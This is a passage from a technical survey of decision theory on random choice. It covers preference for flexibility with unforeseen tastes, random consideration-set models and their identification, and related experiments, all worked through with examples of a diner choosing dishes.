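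The last step is to make the probabilities agree. A ranking of menus fits any positive probabilities once the utilities are rescaled to compensate, so Ahn and Sarver use the probabilities with which the tastes actually occur. The rescaling doesn't change the best option in any state, so the orders still fit.

Under Theorem 2, the probabilities are unique. The utilities are unique up to a positive factor that is the same in all states and a constant that can differ between states but has no effect on any choice. We can therefore meaningfully say that losing steak on a steak evening is worse for this diner than losing chicken on a chicken evening, which matters when deciding which dish to take off the menu.

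### Are the beliefs correct?

The rescaling step works for any two sets of positive probabilities. The axioms therefore require the person to expect exactly the tastes that occur, but they don't require the expected proportions to be right. The second diner in the table thinks that steak and chicken evenings are equally likely. If this diner in fact wants steak nine times out of ten, they rank all menus as the first diner does and order the same meals, so Ahn and Sarver's method attributes the first diner's beliefs to both.

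Ahn and Sarver present this as a choice of scale. Of all the beliefs that fit the menu ranking, they select the ones that match the observed frequencies. In models with objective states such as the weather, the analyst usually assumes that a prize has the same value in every state. Ahn and Sarver argue that their choice is more compelling because frequencies are observable and equal value is not. That is a fair argument for a diner with years of experience, but it is much less convincing for a traveller who keeps paying for changeable tickets because they overestimate how often their plans will change. An analyst using the method would conclude that the traveller's beliefs are right and that changing a ticket is extraordinarily valuable to them on the rare occasions when they do it.

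### Unforeseen tastes and unused options

A person's ranking of menus can't show that they have failed to foresee a taste, because an unforeseen taste doesn't affect the ranking, but their later choices from a menu can. Suppose a diner expects to want only steak or chicken, with probabilities .9 and .1, but actually wants steak on 72 per cent of evenings, chicken on 8 per cent and fish on 20 per cent. When choosing a restaurant, they place no value on adding fish to {steak, chicken}. Axiom 1 holds because they order each option they valued in advance on some evenings, but Axiom 2 fails because they also order fish.

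Theorem 3 covers such people. Axiom 1 holds by itself if and only if the anticipated tastes are a subset of those that occur, and the person's beliefs are the actual probabilities conditional on that subset. In the example, these conditional probabilities are .72/.8 = .9 and .08/.8 = .1. The proof again makes the beliefs match by rescaling the utilities, so the data don't show that the diner is right about the relative odds of steak and chicken.

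Theorem 4 is the matching uniqueness result. The probabilities of all tastes, including unforeseen ones, are unique, and utilities are comparable across the anticipated states. But the utility scale in each unforeseen state is arbitrary. The observer knows that the diner wants fish on one evening in five but not how much the diner would mind going without it, because the diner never considered fish when choosing a restaurant.

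The theorem is about completely unforeseen contingencies. Ahn and Sarver consider it more realistic that people partly sense what they are missing, as in Kreps's proposal, but leave this out of their model.

If Axiom 2 holds and Axiom 1 fails, the person anticipates tastes that never occur. For example, someone might prefer a menu with steak added but always order fish. Ahn and Sarver interpret this as a pure preference for freedom of choice. It could equally be a mistaken forecast by someone who keeps expecting to want steak, or the person may want steak some evenings and not notice it on the menu. The failure is also hard to establish, because Axiom 1 requires only that steak be chosen with positive probability, and a diner who has not ordered it in a hundred visits might still do so on the next.

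### An experiment with work contracts

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis*, tested both axioms on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers added pairs of three-digit numbers. Low-target contracts paid a little for a few correct sums, high-target contracts paid more for many, and flexible contracts let the worker aim for either target. One flexible contract paid 20 cents for 20 sums and 40 cents for 50.

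Dean and McNeill left out of the main results the participants who made dominated choices, about half of the total. Of the rest, 94 per cent never strictly preferred a contract with fewer targets, and 48 per cent were willing to pay for the flexible contract over both others in at least one version of the contracts.

People's choices between contracts mostly matched the targets they later used. As Axiom 1 suggests, people who paid to add the high target to the low one were significantly more likely to use the high target, and the same was true of the low target. Dean and McNeill tested Axiom 2 after excluding people who were indifferent. Of those who used the low target, 96 per cent strictly preferred the flexible contract to the one with only the high target. Of those who used the high target, 83 per cent strictly preferred the flexible contract to the one with only the low target, and the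 other 17 per cent used an option they had not been willing to pay for.

Dean and McNeill estimated choice probabilities for the participants as a whole and for groups with similar menu preferences, but the theorems are about one person. Their design also had no menus of lotteries, so they couldn't test independence or linearity, which are needed to identify the tastes.

### Learning and repetition

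Ahn and Sarver raise an objection to their own approach. Testing the axioms takes many observations, and a person who has once been surprised by a craving for fish will expect it the next time. That person's ranking of menus then changes while the observer is still collecting data. Ahn and Sarver think any choice-based model of unforeseen contingencies has this problem.

How serious the objection is depends on the order of events. A surprise changes what the diner expects, but it need not change what they want on a given evening. An observer can therefore record the whole ranking of menus before any meals, so that what the diner learns from the meals cannot affect the ranking. If the observer then asks again, and the diner is now willing to pay to keep fish on the menu, that is further evidence that they had not foreseen wanting it. The remaining weakness is that questions about menus with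 fish may prompt the diner to think of fish. The objection still holds for someone who keeps choosing restaurants and meals in turn, as would be the case in most real data.

Dean and McNeill's participants worked under assigned contracts before they chose between contracts, so they had some idea of how they would feel about the sums. This experience makes them better suited to a test of Theorem 1 but also makes it harder to observe anyone in the situation of Theorem 3.

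Observing many people once each keeps learning from affecting the data, but the choice frequencies may then come from people with different fixed tastes, none of whom has a reason to pay for a longer menu.

Even without learning, the frequencies may not measure tastes. In *Repeated Choice*, Lu and Saito (2019) model a person who knows from the start how their tastes will vary and repeatedly faces the same menu, while an observer sees the long-run frequencies. In one example, the person chooses every day between $5 for certain and a coin flip between $10 and nothing. Someone who likes uncertainty to be resolved early takes the coin flip a larger share of the time as the repetitions become more frequent, since a bad result today leaves a chance of a good one tomorrow. The observer can safely ignore the repetition only under the standard model of choice over time, where utility is additive across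 periods.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions several times. In one treatment, they repeated the questions in a row and told people beforehand that they would do so. A large majority still gave varying answers. Tastes can hardly change that quickly, so at least some of the variation must have another cause. People may be mixing deliberately, which would contradict extremeness. But in an experiment by Adeney (2026), fewer than 15 per cent of observations fitted a strict preference for mixtures, and about 75 per cent fitted stochastic choice.

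Mistakes are another possible cause, and the paired data can help detect them. If a steak lover orders chicken by accident on one evening in ten, they have no reason to value having chicken on the menu, so Axiom 2 fails. But an unforeseen taste for chicken would produce the same failure.

### Other ways to find the beliefs

If an observer calculates a person's beliefs from choice frequencies, those same frequencies can't show whether the beliefs are accurate. Observers can instead infer the beliefs from menu choices alone, by finding something whose value doesn't depend on the person's taste.

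Dekel and colleagues suggest using money to measure how likely the diner thinks they are to want each dish. Suppose that a dollar is worth the same to the diner whatever they want to eat, and that the dishes differ enough in value that a dollar off one of them wouldn't change the order. A dollar off the steak then benefits the diner only on evenings when they want steak. If they are indifferent between that discount and 90 cents off whatever they order, they think they will want steak with probability .9. The second diner in the table, who expects to want steak half the time, would be indifferent between a dollar off the steak and 50 cents off any order. Dekel and colleagues left the axioms for such a model to later work, and Ahn and Sarver credit Pablo Schenone with an identification result along these lines in 2010.

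Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses objective states such as the weather. A diner chooses among plans that assign a menu to each state. The weather can affect how likely they are to want steak, but not how much they enjoy it when they do. Suppose cold and warm days are equally likely, and every menu has a mostly-steak lottery and a mostly-chicken lottery. If the diner is indifferent between raising the chance of steak in the first lottery by 2 percentage points on cold days and by 3 points on warm days, they must be 1.5 times as likely to want steak on a cold day, because the utility gap is the same on both kinds of day. Likewise, if they are indifferent between raising the chance of chicken in the second lottery by 4 points on cold days and by 1 point on warm days, they are a quarter as likely to want chicken when it is cold. The only beliefs that fit both ratios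 are that the diner wants steak with probability .9 on cold days and .6 on warm days.

The method fails if the weather has no effect on what the diner expects to want. In general, the objective states must produce at least as many linearly independent sets of beliefs as there are tastes. Ahn and Sarver also mention a third approach, by Vijay Krishna and Sadowski, which uses the value of future menus in a model with many periods.

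The observer can use either money or the weather to measure the diner's beliefs before the diner orders, and then test those beliefs against the orders. A diner who would accept 50 cents off everything in place of a dollar off the steak, and who then orders steak on nine evenings out of ten, satisfies both of Ahn and Sarver's axioms but misjudges how likely they are to order steak.

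## Random consideration with one fixed preference

A diner with fixed tastes may still order different dishes, because on some evenings they overlook part of the menu. In the models below, a person has one fixed, strict ordering of the options, but their attention is random.

The consideration set is the part of a menu that the person notices and compares. An attention rule gives, for each menu A and each subset T of A, the probability π(T, A) that T is the consideration set. The person then picks the best option in T, so

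ρ(a, A) = the sum of π(T, A) over all T in which a is the best option.

In some versions T can be empty, and the person then gets the default option, such as ordering nothing.

An observer who sees what a diner orders but not the consideration sets can't learn anything about the diner's tastes without some restriction on π. Any data fit any preference ordering if we suppose that the diner notices only one dish each time, and that this dish is a with probability ρ(a, A) when the menu is A.

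### Noticing each option separately

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that the person notices each option a with a fixed probability γ(a), strictly between 0 and 1, regardless of what else is on the menu and what else they notice. The person chooses a if they notice it and overlook everything better, so

ρ(a, A) = γ(a) × the product of 1 − γ(b) over all b in A that are better than a.

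Suppose a diner prefers steak to chicken and chicken to fish, and notices them independently with probabilities .5, .6 and .8. With all three on the menu, they order steak with probability .5, chicken with probability .5 × .6 = .3 and fish with probability .5 × .4 × .8 = .16. They notice nothing with probability .5 × .4 × .2 = .04.

| Menu | Steak | Chicken | Fish | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
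| {steak} | .5 | | | .5 |
| {chicken} | | .6 | | .4 |
| {fish} | | | .8 | .2 |
| {steak, chicken} | .5 | .3 | | .2 |
| {steak, fish} | .5 | | .4 | .1 |
| {chicken, fish} | | .6 | .32 | .08 |
| {steak, chicken, fish} | .5 | .3 | .16 | .04 |

A dish can sell well because people like it or because they notice it, so sales can be a poor guide to tastes. With the same ordering but noticing probabilities of 4/9 for steak, 1/2 for chicken and 9/10 for fish, two-dish menus give a cycle. Fish outsells steak (.5 to .44), chicken outsells fish (.5 to .45), and steak outsells chicken (.44 to .28), although the diner's preference is transitive.

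The odds between two dishes also depend on what else is available, which Luce's rule does not allow. In the table, the odds of steak against fish are .5 to .4 without chicken and .5 to .16 with it, because adding chicken lowers the probability of fish but not of steak. The same dependence appears in a well-known puzzle, in which a traveller can take a train or a blue bus and a red bus is then added. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, the effect on the odds of the blue bus against the train depends on the traveller's taste, whereas economists usually argue that these odds must fall because the two buses compete for the same passengers. Suppose the traveller notices each vehicle with probability one half, and picks a bus at random if they notice both and want one. If they prefer the train, the odds of the blue bus against the train fall from .5 to .375 when the red bus is added. If they prefer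 buses, the odds rise from 2 to 3, because they now take the train only if they overlook both buses.

### Recovering the ranking and the attention

Manzini and Mariotti's working paper lists five conditions on the data, but the version published in 2014 needs only two. Those two conditions concern the impact of b on a, the factor by which the probability of choosing a changes when b is removed from the menu.

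- **Asymmetry:** if removing b changes the probability of a, then removing a from the same menu does not change the probability of b.
- **Independence:** the impact of b on a is the same in every menu that contains both, and so is the impact of b on the default.

The data must include choice probabilities for every menu, and every available option must have a positive probability. A short argument then shows that the two conditions are sufficient. Let γ(a) be the probability of choosing a when it is the only option. Removing a from {a} raises the default's probability from 1 − γ(a) to 1. By independence, removing a multiplies the default's probability by 1/(1 − γ(a)) in every menu that contains a. The default's probability in a menu is therefore the product of 1 − γ(b) over all options b in the menu.

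In a menu of two options, a and b, the choice probabilities add up to 1 − (1 − γ(a))(1 − γ(b)) = γ(a) + γ(b) − γ(a)γ(b). By asymmetry, at least one option, say a, has the same probability as when it was alone, which leaves γ(b)(1 − γ(a)) for b. We rank a above b. By independence, in every menu b does not affect the probability of a, and the presence of a multiplies the probability of b by 1 − γ(a). This gives the formula for all menus.

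It remains to show that the ranking has no cycles. If a ranked above b, b above c and c above a, the formula's probabilities for the three options and the default would add up to 1 − γ(a)γ(b)γ(c), which is less than 1.

In the table, removing steak from {steak, chicken} doubles the orders for chicken, and removing chicken leaves the orders for steak unchanged, so the diner prefers steak. The one-dish menus give the probabilities of noticing. If these menus are missing, the default in menus of two dishes is enough:

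γ(a) = 1 − √(d(a, b) × d(a, c) / d(b, c)),

where d(a, b) is the default's probability in the menu {a, b}. For steak this is 1 − √(.2 × .1 / .08) = .5.

### The same choices as random utility

These choices could also come from a diner who reads the whole menu but has random tastes. Let the state be the set T of all dishes that the diner would notice if they were available. The probability of T is the product of γ(a) over the dishes in T and 1 − γ(a) over the others. In state T, each dish in T has its usual utility, and every other dish has the utility of the default, which is lower than the usual utility of any dish. The diner breaks ties in favour of the default.

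The diner in state {chicken, fish}, which has probability .5 × .6 × .8 = .24, now orders chicken whenever it is available and fish when it isn't. The diner in state {chicken}, which has probability .06, orders chicken if it is available and nothing otherwise. The probability of chicken in the full menu is the sum of these two, .3. The distribution over states is the same for every menu, so this is a random utility model, and the independent rule satisfies regularity and all the Block–Marschak inequalities. If we rank unnoticed dishes just below the default, each state becomes a strict ordering and we need no tie-breaking rule.

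Manzini and Mariotti describe the second diner as being "in the mood" for some dishes and not for others. The diners' choices can't distinguish them, but their reactions to a waiter's mistake might. If they order chicken and the waiter brings steak, the diner who overlooked the steak will be pleased, and the one who wasn't in the mood for it won't be.

### When nobody records the people who choose nothing

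Shops and restaurants seldom know how many people looked and left without choosing. Horan (2018), in *Random Consideration and Choice*, studies only the choices of people who picked something, dividing each item's probability by 1 minus the probability of the default. The result is the same as if a person who notices nothing looks again until they notice something. After this adjustment, the probabilities of steak, chicken and fish in the full menu are about .52, .31 and .17.

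The earlier test for the ranking no longer works, because adding a dish now lowers the probability of every other dish. For instance, adding fish to {steak, chicken} cuts the probability of steak from .625 to .52. But the odds between dishes in each menu are the same as in the earlier model, so we can still use them to find the ranking. The odds of steak against chicken don't depend on whether fish is available, and those of chicken against fish don't depend on steak. Adding chicken, however, raises the odds of steak against fish from 1.25 to 3.125. So chicken must be the middle dish, and steak must be the best because it gains relative to fish.

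The observer can also work out how likely the diner is to notice each dish. Adding chicken to the menu cuts the odds of fish against steak to 1.25/3.125 = .4 of their previous value, so the diner overlooks chicken with probability .4 and notices it with probability .6. The odds between chicken and each of the other two dishes then give noticing probabilities of .5 for steak and .8 for fish. The observer can then calculate that 4 per cent of diners ordered nothing. These inferences require at least three dishes, because with two dishes either ranking fits any sales figures.

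Horan proves that four conditions characterise these data:

- Adding an option strictly lowers the probability of every other option.
- Among any three options, exactly one pair has odds that change when the third option is added.
- The factor by which an option changes the odds between two others is the same in every menu.
- If two different options both change the odds of a against b, the sizes of the changes are proportional to the odds of those options against b.

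This version is also a random utility model, and the utilities of different options are independent. Horan's proof grew out of a resampling argument by the economist Andrew Ellis. Suppose the person looks at the menu in rounds. A dish has more utility the earlier the round in which they would first notice it, and the fixed preference decides between dishes with the same round. The available dish with the highest utility is then the one the person picks when they first notice anything, and the utility of each dish depends only on its own round.

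### Attention that depends on the menu

A long menu may leave less attention for each dish, so γ(a) might depend on the menu. But if it can vary freely with the menu, the model again fits everything. Even if we wrongly assume that the diner likes fish best and steak least, we can reproduce the table's order probabilities for the full menu exactly by having them notice fish with probability .16, chicken with probability .3/.84 ≈ .36 and steak with probability .5/.54 ≈ .93. Manzini and Mariotti show that this works for any ranking and any data in which every option has a positive probability. They defend fixed probabilities by citing a 2010 study by van Nierop and colleagues, which found that shoppers' consideration of different brands was roughly uncorrelated. That supports the assumption that brands are noticed independently, but it is weaker evidence that the probabilities are the same for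 every menu.

Two other rules relax independence but keep some restrictions. Ryan (2026) describes the first, Victor Aguiar's random-category rule, in *Category-dependent preferences and stochastic choice*. The person draws a category, or set of options, from a distribution that is the same for every menu, and considers whatever in that category is available. Suppose a diner who prefers steak to fish looks only at the grill section (steak and fish) on half of all evenings and only at the roasts (chicken) on the other half. With everything available, they order steak and chicken equally often. If the kitchen runs out of steak, they order fish whenever they would have ordered steak.

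The default's probability in a menu is the total probability of the categories that have nothing on that menu. An observer who knows this probability for every menu can therefore calculate the probability of each category. The rule requires that none of these category probabilities be negative and that the relation "adding a changes the probability of b" have no cycles. The revealed ranking may be incomplete. In the example, steak and chicken never share a category, so no choice could show which one the diner prefers. Aguiar's rule is a random utility model for the same reason as the independent rule, with the category as the state.

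The second rule, by Richard Brady and John Rehbeck, gives each set of options T a weight w(T), including the empty set. The probability of considering T is its share of the total weight of all the subsets of the menu. Adding an option brings new sets into the competition, and this can break regularity. Horan retells an example of Brady and Rehbeck's, which the following weights produce when steak is the best dish and fish the worst:

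| Set | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| empty set | 1 |
| {steak} | 1 |
| {chicken} | 3 |
| {fish} | 1 |
| {steak, chicken} | 1 |
| {steak, fish} | 1 |
| {chicken, fish} | 8 |
| {steak, chicken, fish} | 4 |

From {steak, chicken}, the diner orders steak with probability 2/6. Adding fish introduces four more sets with a total weight of 14, and those containing steak have a weight of 5, so the probability of steak rises to (2 + 5)/(6 + 14) = 7/20. This violation disappears if the data leave out the default. Steak's share of the dishes ordered then falls from 2/5 to 7/19, and Horan gives a distribution over orderings that explains all such shares in the example. By contrast, data that fit a random utility model with the default included always fit one without it.

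Under Brady and Rehbeck's rule, when the best dish on a menu sells out, the probabilities of all the other dishes and of the default grow by the same factor. The subsets without that dish are exactly the subsets of the shorter menu, and they keep the same weights. The diner with the grill section and the roasts breaks this rule, because without steak only the orders for fish increase.

Ryan gives a new proof that the independent rule is exactly the overlap between random categories and weights on sets. Let x be the best dish on a menu. With random categories, worse dishes don't affect x, so its probability is the same as when it is alone, γ(x). With weights on sets, the default's probability in the whole menu is then 1 − γ(x) times its probability in the menu without x. Repeating this step for the remaining dishes, from best to worst, shows that the default's probability is the product of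 1 − γ over the whole menu. The default's probabilities determine those of the categories, so the categories must have the probabilities that independent noticing produces.

### Monotonic attention

Instead of a formula for attention, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, assume only that consideration sets compete. If b is not in T, removing b from the menu can't make T less likely:

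π(T, A) ≤ π(T, A − b),

where A − b is the menu A without b. Attention with this property is called monotonic. The independent rule, random categories and weights on sets all have it, and so do some rules in which attention follows a list.

Under this assumption, if removing b lowers the probability of a, the person prefers a to b. To prove it, split ρ(a, A) into the occasions when the person notices b and those when they don't. On the second kind of occasion, the consideration set is some T that does not contain b and in which a is best. Each such T is at least as likely when the menu is A − b, so these occasions contribute at most ρ(a, A − b) in total. Therefore

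ρ(a, A) − ρ(a, A − b) ≤ the probability that the person notices b and still chooses a.

If the left side is positive, the person sometimes notices both options and picks a, so they prefer a to b.

Suppose again that a diner prefers steak to chicken and chicken to fish. With all three available, they notice everything with probability 2/3, only chicken and fish with probability 1/6, and only fish with probability 1/6. With two dishes available, they notice both half the time and only the worse one half the time. Attention is monotonic because each smaller set becomes more likely on a shorter menu that contains it. The diner orders steak with probability 2/3 from the full menu but 1/2 from either pair that includes it, which violates regularity. An observer who doesn't know the ranking can infer that the diner prefers steak to both other dishes, but can't rank chicken against fish, because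 the diner orders each of those more often when any other dish is removed.

The same reasoning applies to the decoy experiments by Huber, Payne and Puto. The observer infers from the rise in the dominating option's share that people prefer that option to the decoy, which is how the experimenters designed the options. This inference assumes that the decoy changed people's attention and not their tastes.

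Cattaneo and colleagues prove that nothing more can be inferred, except by chaining, as when a over b and b over c give a over c. Take any ordering that agrees with all the inferences. For each option a on a menu A, let ρ(a, A) be the probability that the person considers exactly a and the options on A that are worse than a. The model then reproduces the observed choice probabilities. Attention is also monotonic, because a violation would require that removing some option b better than a lowered the probability of a, and the ordering would then rank a above b. So data on all menus fit the model if and only if the inferences contain no cycle.

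The model therefore reveals nothing about preferences whenever regularity holds. In the first table of this section, monotonic attention leaves all six orderings possible, whereas independent noticing leaves only one. The extra information comes entirely from the stronger assumption, which can be wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a customer who prefers c to a and a to b, but who usually searches on an engine that lists c last, and often on screens too small to show all three. Brady and Rehbeck's formula fits the customer's choices perfectly (with a weight of zero on one set) but wrongly ranks c last. Monotonic attention implies only that the customer prefers a to b, which is true.

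With a modest extra assumption, the analyst can infer more about the diner's preference. Suppose that when two dishes are available and there is no default, the diner notices both at least as often as each one alone. Then a dish that sells more than half the time in a pair is the better one. The worse dish sells only when the diner notices it alone, so if it sold more than half the time, the diner would also have to notice both dishes more than half the time, which is impossible. Cattaneo and colleagues let the analyst replace one half with a stricter threshold. The assumption holds for the diner in the first table but fails for the one whose sales formed a cycle. That diner notices fish alone more often than steak and fish together, and the method would wrongly rank fish above steak.

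When some menus are missing, the observer must also consider what the missing data could be. Suppose that four dishes, a, b, c and d, sell equally well when all are available. When a is removed, the probabilities of b and d each fall from 1/4 to 1/5, so the diner prefers both to a. When b and d are both removed, the probability of a also falls to 1/5, so the diner must prefer a to at least one of them. These data don't fit the model, although comparing only menus that differ by one dish reveals no contradiction.

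As *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) notes, the model is best suited to repeated choices by one person. In a group with different tastes, a fall in sales of a when b is removed shows only that some members prefer a to b.

### Rankings that differ between categories

Ryan's own model differs from Aguiar's random categories only in letting the person have a different ranking for each category, as long as any two options that appear together in several categories have the same order in all of them. Suppose a diner thinks of steak and chicken, chicken and fish, or steak and fish, each with probability 1/3, and prefers chicken, fish and steak respectively. A dish offered alone sells with probability 2/3. When two dishes are offered, the preferred one still sells with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3.

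Adding chicken to the menu lowers the probability of ordering steak, adding fish lowers that of chicken, and adding steak lowers that of fish. No fixed ranking with random categories can produce this cycle, and neither can weights on sets. But the diner never faces the cycle, because they never compare all three dishes at once. Ryan proves that a model of this kind exists if and only if the category probabilities calculated from the default are nonnegative and no two options ever affect each other's probabilities. The choices are still consistent with random utility and, since regularity holds, with monotonic attention under a fixed ranking. The new model adds nothing in population data, because any mixture of such people makes the same choices as some mixture of people with fixed rankings.

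### Options that bring others to mind

Li, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, start with a model in which people notice each option independently, then add links between options. If there is a link from fish to steak, a diner who notices fish also thinks of steak. This continues until no link leads to anything new, and the diner then picks the best available dish that has come to mind.

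With the probabilities from the first table and this one link, the diner orders steak from {steak} with probability .5. From {steak, fish} they order steak unless they notice neither dish, so the probability is 1 − .5 × .2 = .9. Regularity fails because adding fish makes the diner more likely to order steak. Attention is still monotonic, because when fish is on the menu and the diner doesn't notice it, their consideration set is the same as it would be without fish on the menu. Removing fish lowers the probability that they order steak, so the observer correctly infers that the diner prefers steak to fish.

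Links also work for options that people can see but not choose. If the kitchen has run out of fish but the menu still lists it, steak keeps its probability of .9. Li and colleagues suggest that Porsche might not mind that Xiaomi launched a car that looked like the Taycan, since people who noticed it would think of the Porsche. The observer can recover the ranking, the probabilities of noticing and all the links by varying both what is visible and what is available. If every option is always visible, the observer still learns the ranking, but learns only whether one option leads to another, directly or through others, and can't separate the attention paid to options that lead to each other. Without links, the model reduces to Manzini and Mariotti's.

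### What each model forbids

In the table, one dish takes orders from another if adding it lowers the other's probability.

| Model | Can a longer menu raise a dish's sales? | Other patterns that the model forbids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent noticing | No | Two dishes that take orders from each other; a dish that takes a different fraction of another's orders in different menus |
| Random categories | No | A cycle in which each dish takes orders from the next |
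| Category-dependent rankings | No | Two dishes that take orders from each other |
| Weights on sets | Yes | Sales of the other dishes that grow by different factors when the best dish is removed |
| Associative networks | Yes | Two visible dishes that each affect the other's sales by being available and not sold out |
| Monotonic attention | Yes | A cycle in which each dish sells less when the next one is removed |

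The last pattern can occur in practice. Suppose a diner always picks steak over chicken, chicken over fish and fish over steak when only those two are available, but sometimes orders each of the three when all are available. The diner stops ordering steak when chicken is removed, chicken when fish is removed, and fish when steak is removed. Under monotonic attention, these changes imply that the diner prefers steak to chicken, chicken to fish and fish to steak. This is a cycle, so no monotonic attention rule with a fixed preference can explain the orders.

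If choosing the default means that the person noticed nothing, all six models also imply that adding options to a menu can't make the default more likely. If the shoppers at the two tables in the jam experiment were alike, the models therefore can't explain the choice overload observed there, where more shoppers left the larger table without buying jam. Monotonic attention can still fit the result if buying nothing is an ordinary option that shoppers compare with the jams they notice. In that case, if the larger table also had all the jams from the smaller one, the result would imply that shoppers prefer buying nothing to at least one of the added jams.

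## Random consideration with random preferences

The diners in the last section had one fixed ranking and noticed different dishes on different evenings. In data from many people, tastes differ as well. The joint model lets both vary. A person draws a strict ordering from a distribution μ and a consideration set from an attention rule π, and picks the best option in the set. If the two draws are independent,

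ρ(a, A) = Σ π(T, A) × (the probability under μ that a is the best option in T),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of A that contain a.

### Why any data fit

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, prove that every random choice rule has this form. Suppose diners split evenly between steak and chicken when only those two are available, but 70 per cent order steak, 20 per cent chicken and 10 per cent fish when the menu has all three. Steak gains from the addition of fish, so random preferences with full attention can't explain the data. The joint model can, using the same construction that makes any data fit a fixed preference, in which each diner notices exactly one dish:

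| Menu | Notices only steak | Notices only chicken | Notices only fish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {steak, chicken} | .5 | .5 | |
| {steak, chicken, fish} | .7 | .2 | .1 |

Tastes play no part in these orders, so μ can be any distribution at all.

The opposite explanation is that everyone reads the whole menu and tastes change with the menu. Half of those who see the short menu prefer steak to chicken, and 70 per cent of those who see the long one like steak best.

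Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, impose two conditions, each of which rules out one of these explanations.

- **Stability:** the distribution μ is the same for every menu.
- **Monotonic attention:** among people with any given ordering, removing an option from the menu can't make a consideration set without that option less likely.

The one-dish explanation is stable, but its attention is not monotonic, because removing fish lowers the probability of noticing only steak from .7 to .5. The whole-menu explanation has monotonic attention, because everyone considers the whole menu, but is not stable. The same two constructions work for any data, so neither condition is testable by itself.

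Together they do. Kashaev and Aguiar give an example with four options, here four dishes, in which everyone notices at least one dish:

| Menu | What people order |
| --- | --- |
| {soup, steak} | Always soup |
| {soup, steak, fish} | Always steak |
| {soup, chicken} | Always soup |
| {soup, chicken, fish} | Always chicken |
| {steak, fish} | Always steak |
| {steak, chicken, fish} | Sometimes fish |

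Nobody orders steak from {soup, steak}, so nobody notices only steak, and nobody who prefers steak to soup notices both. By monotonic attention, when fish is added to the menu, it is still true that nobody notices only steak and that nobody who prefers steak to soup notices only those two dishes. But everyone orders steak from the larger menu, so everyone must notice both steak and fish and prefer steak to fish. By the same argument, everyone prefers chicken to fish.

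By stability, the people who face {steak, chicken, fish} have these preferences too, so they order fish only if they notice nothing else. Monotonic attention then implies that some people notice only fish when the menu is {steak, fish}, and so order it. But nobody orders fish from that menu, so the data contradict the model.

### What the two conditions allow

Cattaneo and colleagues describe a person with a fixed ordering and monotonic attention. A population that satisfies both conditions is a mixture of such people, and μ gives the share with each ordering. The random utility model is the special case in which everyone notices every available option.

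The mixture can produce choice data that neither special case can. Suppose half of a population has the ordering steak > fish > chicken, half has chicken > fish > steak, and everyone reads the full menu. Half order steak and half order chicken. If chicken is unavailable, the steak lovers notice only fish, and if steak is unavailable, the chicken lovers notice only fish. Everyone then orders fish from either shorter menu, so removing chicken cuts steak sales and removing steak cuts chicken sales. One fixed ordering with monotonic attention cannot produce these data, because they would imply both that steak is better than chicken and that chicken is better than steak. Random preferences with full attention cannot produce them either, because the data violate regularity.

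Kashaev and Aguiar turn the two conditions into a linear program, which has a solution exactly when the data fit the model. The test needs neither a default option nor choices from every menu. The drawback of this generality is that the data may reveal very little about tastes. With one fixed preference, monotonic attention reveals nothing about tastes when choices from all menus satisfy regularity. The same is true with random preferences, because every distribution μ over orderings can then reproduce the choices.

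### Why stability is weaker than independence

Stability restricts how tastes vary with the menu, but not how attention varies with tastes. Kashaev and Aguiar show the difference with two options. When both steak and chicken are on the menu, each person notices only one of them, and the population divides as follows:

| | Notices only steak | Notices only chicken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers steak | 1/3 | 1/6 |
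| Prefers chicken | 1/6 | 1/3 |

When a menu has one dish, everyone notices it. The distribution of preferences is stable because half of the people prefer steak to chicken whichever menu they face. Attention is monotonic because a steak lover notices only steak with probability 2/3 when chicken is available and with probability 1 when it isn't. But tastes and attention are not independent. If they were, each cell of the table would be 1/4.

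Half of all orders are for steak in either case, so we can't tell from sales which case is true. The difference matters to the diners, because two thirds of them get the dish they prefer in the table, while only half would under independence.

Tastes and attention can be naturally linked when people look through a menu only until they find something good enough. A steak lover who reaches the steak stops there, while a chicken lover reads on. What people consider therefore depends on their tastes, even though those tastes don't change with the menu. Attention is also monotonic if the standard for "good enough" and the way people search are the same for every menu.

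### Measuring attention with the default

Aguiar and colleagues restore testable content in another way. They keep independence, choose a specific attention rule in advance and use the default option to measure attention. They need choice probabilities for every menu, and they assume that people take the default only when they notice nothing else, so how often people take it depends on their attention and not on their tastes.

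In Brady and Rehbeck's rule, sets of options compete according to their weights. Suppose there are two dishes, steak and chicken, and diners order nothing with probability 1/3 when only steak is available, 1/4 when only chicken is, and 0.1 when both are.

1. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1 over all subsets of {steak, chicken}. The empty set then has the weight .1. The total weight of the subsets of any menu is .1 divided by the default's probability in that menu, which gives .3 for {steak} and .4 for {chicken}. Subtracting leaves weights of .2 for {steak}, .3 for {chicken} and .4 for the pair.

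2. Remove the effect of attention from the orders. Suppose that half of all diners order steak when both dishes are available. Of these, 20 percentage points come from people who noticed only steak. The other 30 points come from the 40 per cent who noticed both, so 75 per cent of people prefer steak.

3. Do this for every menu and check whether some μ produces the resulting probabilities. This is the usual test of the random utility model, applied to the choices that people would have made with full attention.

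Steak's share of the dishes ordered is .5/.9, or 56 per cent, so ignoring attention would understate its popularity. The estimate also depends on the attention rule, since under random categories the same data imply that about 68 per cent prefer steak. With only two dishes, both rules fit the data perfectly.

For a given rule, Aguiar and colleagues prove that the data determine the attention probabilities uniquely. If some people notice everything on each menu, the data also determine the choice probabilities under full attention, and the observer can learn exactly as much about μ as in the random utility model. With four or more options, μ may still not be unique.

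### An experiment with lotteries

Aguiar and colleagues tested several attention rules in an experiment on Mechanical Turk in August and September 2018. The options were five lotteries over tokens, and the default was 12 tokens for certain. Participants had to do arithmetic to work out each prize in a lottery, but the default needed none. The arithmetic had length five at the high cost of consideration, three at the medium cost and one at the low cost.

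Each participant faced either all five lotteries or two menus that split the five, and chose from each menu at all three levels of arithmetic difficulty. The 2,135 participants made 12,297 choices, which covered all 31 menus. They took the default more often when the arithmetic was harder, although the lotteries were the same.

Five options have 120 possible orderings. If people obey expected utility, only 10 are left, because of how the lotteries are built:

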